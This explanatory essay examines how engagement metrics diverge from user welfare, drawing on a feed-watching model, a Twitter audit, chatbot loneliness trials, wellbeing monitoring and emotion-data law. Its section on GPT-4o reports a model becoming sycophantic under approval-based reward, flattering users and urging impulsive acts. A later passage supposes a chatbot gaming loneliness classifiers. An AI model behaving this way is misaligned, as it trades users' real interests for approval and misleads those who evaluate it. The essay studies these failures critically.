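In the model, a user watches one item after another. Her impulsive self reacts first, and with probability *p* the item appeals to it and she goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise her reflective self decides whether to stay. Each item is worth *v* on average to the reflective self, but watching it means giving up *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, the reflective self has had enough with probability 1 − *q*, and later items are then worth nothing to it. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness" and *q* its span.

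The reflective self wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. When it has finished, the impulsive self keeps her watching for another *p*/(1 − *p*). Her expected session length *T* and welfare *S* are therefore

E(*T*) = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

E(*S*) = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the second figure would be negative, she doesn't open the app, and both figures are zero. Suppose the smoker watches short videos to take her mind off cigarettes, with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

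| Feed | *p* | *q* | Items watched | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 8/9 | 9 | 9 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these feeds keep her watching for nine items, but one gives her nine times as much welfare as the other. A platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the videos more moreish, her sessions grow to ten items and her welfare falls to zero. Making the videos any more moreish than that causes her to quit. This is the model's explanation for heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts.

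Moreish content isn't always bad for people. If the more tempting videos are also better, so that *v* = 2 + 0.8*p*, her welfare rises from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to zero at about 0.9, while engagement rises throughout. Engagement can also be misleading when the impulsive self has no influence, for instance if a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have taught her the same thing.

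Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms use surveys to learn what kind of content they have. A platform could ask users how long they had meant to stay. In the third row, the answer would be five items instead of nine. It could also ask how satisfied people are after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. Minimising unwanted time would be a poor goal, though, because unwanted time is also zero for people who never open the app.

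The model treats only the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones, which is a normative assumption. It also leaves out commercial pressure. Edelman and colleagues describe how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric for the recommender system, then daily active users for the company and quarterly revenue for investors. Under that pressure, a company might keep its feed even if it knew the feed belonged in the third row.

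### What Twitter's algorithm chose

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, compared Twitter's feed with what its users said they wanted. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, retweet, linger or engage in some other way. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants read both sets in random order and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

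Compared with the recent tweets, the algorithm's selection made readers angrier by 0.27 standard deviations and happier by 0.12. It also made them sadder, more anxious, and worse in how they felt about their political opponents. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less upset, because platforms test whether their algorithms keep users coming back.

Overall, participants wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the recent ones (0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted its political tweets less (−0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased time spent on the platform, so the company's usual measure would have hidden this dissatisfaction. In the audit, engagement was on average a weak guide to what people wanted, and it was a bad one for politics.

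The researchers then built a third feed from the tweets that each participant most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry and made readers happier. Part of that improvement may come from having the same person judge both how much she wanted a tweet and how it made her feel. The feed also contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents, but about as much hostility towards them. A desire theorist might approve of this feed, while someone who counts knowledge as part of a good life might not.

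Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit measured their reactions to single tweets, so it couldn't show whether months of such tweets make people's lives worse. Randomised experiments in which people stay off social media come closer to answering that, and in some of them the people who stayed off ended up happier.

### From clicks to states of mind

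Kleinberg et al. (2023) argue in *The Inversion Problem* that algorithms should infer people's mental states, not merely predict their behaviour. They compare this to sonar, which measures how long a sound takes to return. Converting that time into an object's distance requires knowing how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. Inferring preferences from clicks similarly requires a theory of how minds produce clicks, and collecting more clicks doesn't provide that theory. Such a theory amounts to a partial account of the planner in Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem.

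The paper describes a hypothetical smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and reorders it. She has been buying crisps only in small bags because she finishes whatever is in front of her. The pantry detects how quickly she eats them and starts ordering large bags. Its predictions are excellent, but she eats far more crisps than she wants to.

*The Inversion Problem* also describes an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. The algorithm that ranks posts placed those by friends of another race lower in the United States, and those by friends of another religion lower in India, even after the researchers accounted for users' interest in the posts. Users said they valued both groups' posts equally. Facebook's algorithm for suggesting new friends didn't show the same pattern, and people choose friends more deliberately than they scroll. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to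 increase the bias. The researchers could therefore trace the bias to automatic behaviour without any brain data.

The paper's main remedy is to compare signals that differ in how automatic they are, such as clicking on a post and reading it to the end. Suppose users click on one group's posts 30% less than their stated interest would predict, and finish reading them 20% less. On a scale of automaticity, clicking scores 0.9 and finishing scores 0.6. If bias falls in a straight line with automaticity, a fully deliberate choice, with a score of 0, would show no bias. If bias levels off as automaticity falls, some would remain. There are no data below 0.6, so choosing between these possibilities requires a psychological theory.

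Another remedy is to measure preferences carefully in a small sample, learn how they relate to clicks, and apply the result to everyone. Search engines have done something similar. Eye-tracking studies helped researchers measure how much more often people click on a result just because it is near the top of the page, and engineers then corrected for this in their rankings without having to track every user's eyes.

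The paper acknowledges that most of the mathematical models its proposal needs don't exist yet, and that nobody has a method for adapting them to individuals. It defines a preference as what someone would choose more deliberately, but deliberation won't always remove a bias. In Milli and colleagues' audit, ranking by stated preference reduced the number of tweets from political opponents, so people may avoid their opponents on purpose.

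### A chatbot that agreed too much

A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer is a more deliberate signal than lingering on a tweet, but it can also mislead developers. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

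OpenAI trains such models by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. It calls this an early assessment and hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

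OpenAI's checks before the release had the same weakness as the training, because they measured approval, and a model that has learned to win approval will naturally do well on them. In a small trial, the company looked at users' ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and these users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' positive reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

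The episode is a mild version of what Yudkowsky feared from Hibbard's smile detector, since the users' approval was genuine but a poor guide to whether the answers helped them. Giving more weight to deliberate signals wouldn't have prevented it, because someone who asks in a rage whether to quit her job may deliberately reward the answer that tells her to do it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This would help with advice that people come to regret, but would help less when they never find out that the advice was bad.

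### Trials of chatbots and loneliness

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a randomised trial to find out whether chatbots leave people better off. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the trial. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, which made nine groups of about 109. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive use.

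Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report that the assigned voice and topic had no significant effect on these outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse on them. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so this link is only a correlation. Heavy use might make people lonelier, or lonely people might use the chatbot more.

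*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same trial in a way that seems more favourable to voice. Among people who used the chatbot for the same length of time, those with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those with text. But the type of chatbot may have influenced how long people used it, so this comparison loses some of the protection that random assignment gives. The paper also reports that participants as a whole became less lonely over the month and socialised less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change.

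Other experiments have included people who didn't talk to a chatbot. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a study of 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another chatted with a supportive AI "friend", and a third wrote one sentence in a journal. Only the group that texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

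A larger experiment followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that talking to a chatbot could make people feel better about the conversation yet leave them lonelier. If that holds up, a company that optimised for users' ratings of each conversation could make users lonelier while the ratings improved. 404 Media describes a study that surveyed over 2,000 people every three months for a year and also linked more chatbot use with more loneliness, though this doesn't establish that chatbot use caused the loneliness.

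All of these results depend on questionnaires, but the questions were about people's lives rather than the product. That alone was enough to reveal problems that product ratings had missed.

### Reading loneliness from conversations

A company can't send every user a loneliness questionnaire each week, so it may want to estimate loneliness from what people type. Phang and colleagues built 25 classifiers for this kind of task. Each one uses a language model to check a conversation for one thing, such as whether the user's words suggest isolation or whether the chatbot used a pet name. The researchers ran the classifiers on more than three million ChatGPT conversations, and no person read the conversations.

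Most of the heavy users studied rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. For a small number, signs of emotional involvement appeared in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would have hidden these people, who may most need attention.

Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of example conversations and compared the classifiers' results with survey answers from about 400 users. People who said they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, as did people in the trial who had been lonelier at the start. These checks suggest that the classifiers detect real differences between groups, but they don't establish how often the classifiers are right about one person. The researchers say they intended the classifiers to describe overall patterns.

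Some of the classifiers measure the chatbot's behaviour as well as the user's, so a chatbot that calls everyone "sweetie" will appear to have more emotionally involved users. A chatbot trained to improve these scores could also reduce the signs of loneliness by changing the subject whenever someone mentioned being alone.

### A wellbeing score at work

Employers and researchers can collect data other than what people write for others to read. *TrustmeWatcher* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an application that estimates office workers' wellbeing from their computer activity. Between July 2025 and March 2026, 17 people took part for 10 to 28 working days each. The software recorded which applications they used and how they used the keyboard and mouse. Several times a day, they answered nine questions on topics such as mood, tiredness, stress and productivity. A camera and an eye tracker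 also recorded them, but the model didn't use those recordings.

The researchers trained the model on the earlier part of each person's record and tested it on the last part. On a scale from 0 to 6, its mean squared error was 0.78, compared with 1.3 for guessing the average of all participants and 0.85 for guessing each person's own average. So asking someone how she feels for a couple of weeks and predicting her average from then on works nearly as well as monitoring her computer. The test covered only about a tenth of each person's days, often just one or two, and the paper gives no margin of error, so the model's small advantage might be due to chance.

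The wellbeing score is the average of mood, engagement with work and freedom from stress. Yu and colleagues chose these three partly because people's answers to them tended to be correlated, and left out tiredness because it fitted less well. This is a sensible way to make a questionnaire consistent, but it doesn't show that tiredness matters less to how someone's life is going. Counting engagement with work as wellbeing would also suit an employer.

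The application also suggests how to raise a score. A user picks a target score, and the software searches for a way to divide an hour between activities, such as communication and writing, so that the model's prediction is as close as possible to the target. The model has learned only which activities correlate with good ratings. If people send more messages when a project is in trouble, it might suggest sending fewer, which wouldn't fix the project. Yu and colleagues are preparing a second phase in which participants will use these suggestions, and it would be worth testing whether people who follow them feel better.

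### Legal limits on emotional and neural data

An employer who ran such software could learn things its staff would prefer to keep private, and staff might not feel free to refuse. The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

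In its guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing, but not from the content of written text. An employer therefore can't use a webcam to estimate how anxious its staff are, but the ban wouldn't stop it from running classifiers like Phang and colleagues' on their messages, although data-protection law might. Under the guidelines, general monitoring of stress doesn't qualify for the medical exception. The Act doesn't count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, so software that estimated only tiredness would fall outside the ban. The guidelines aren't binding, and the courts may interpret the Act differently.

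Outside work and education, the Act permits most emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk and requires whoever uses it to inform the people it is used on. The high-risk duties take effect later than the ban.

Several governments have also passed laws about brain data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information derived from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells EEG headsets, to delete a former senator's recordings. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025, and Connecticut's law took effect in July 2026. The state laws mostly regulate consent and use, and don't forbid companies from collecting the data.

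California defines neural data as information from measuring the nervous system, and excludes anything inferred from other sources. Headset recordings used to estimate the smoker's craving would therefore count as neural data, but her messages and late-night scrolling would not, though other privacy rules might apply to them. This gives companies a legal as well as a financial reason to rely on behaviour, even where a brain measurement would be more accurate.
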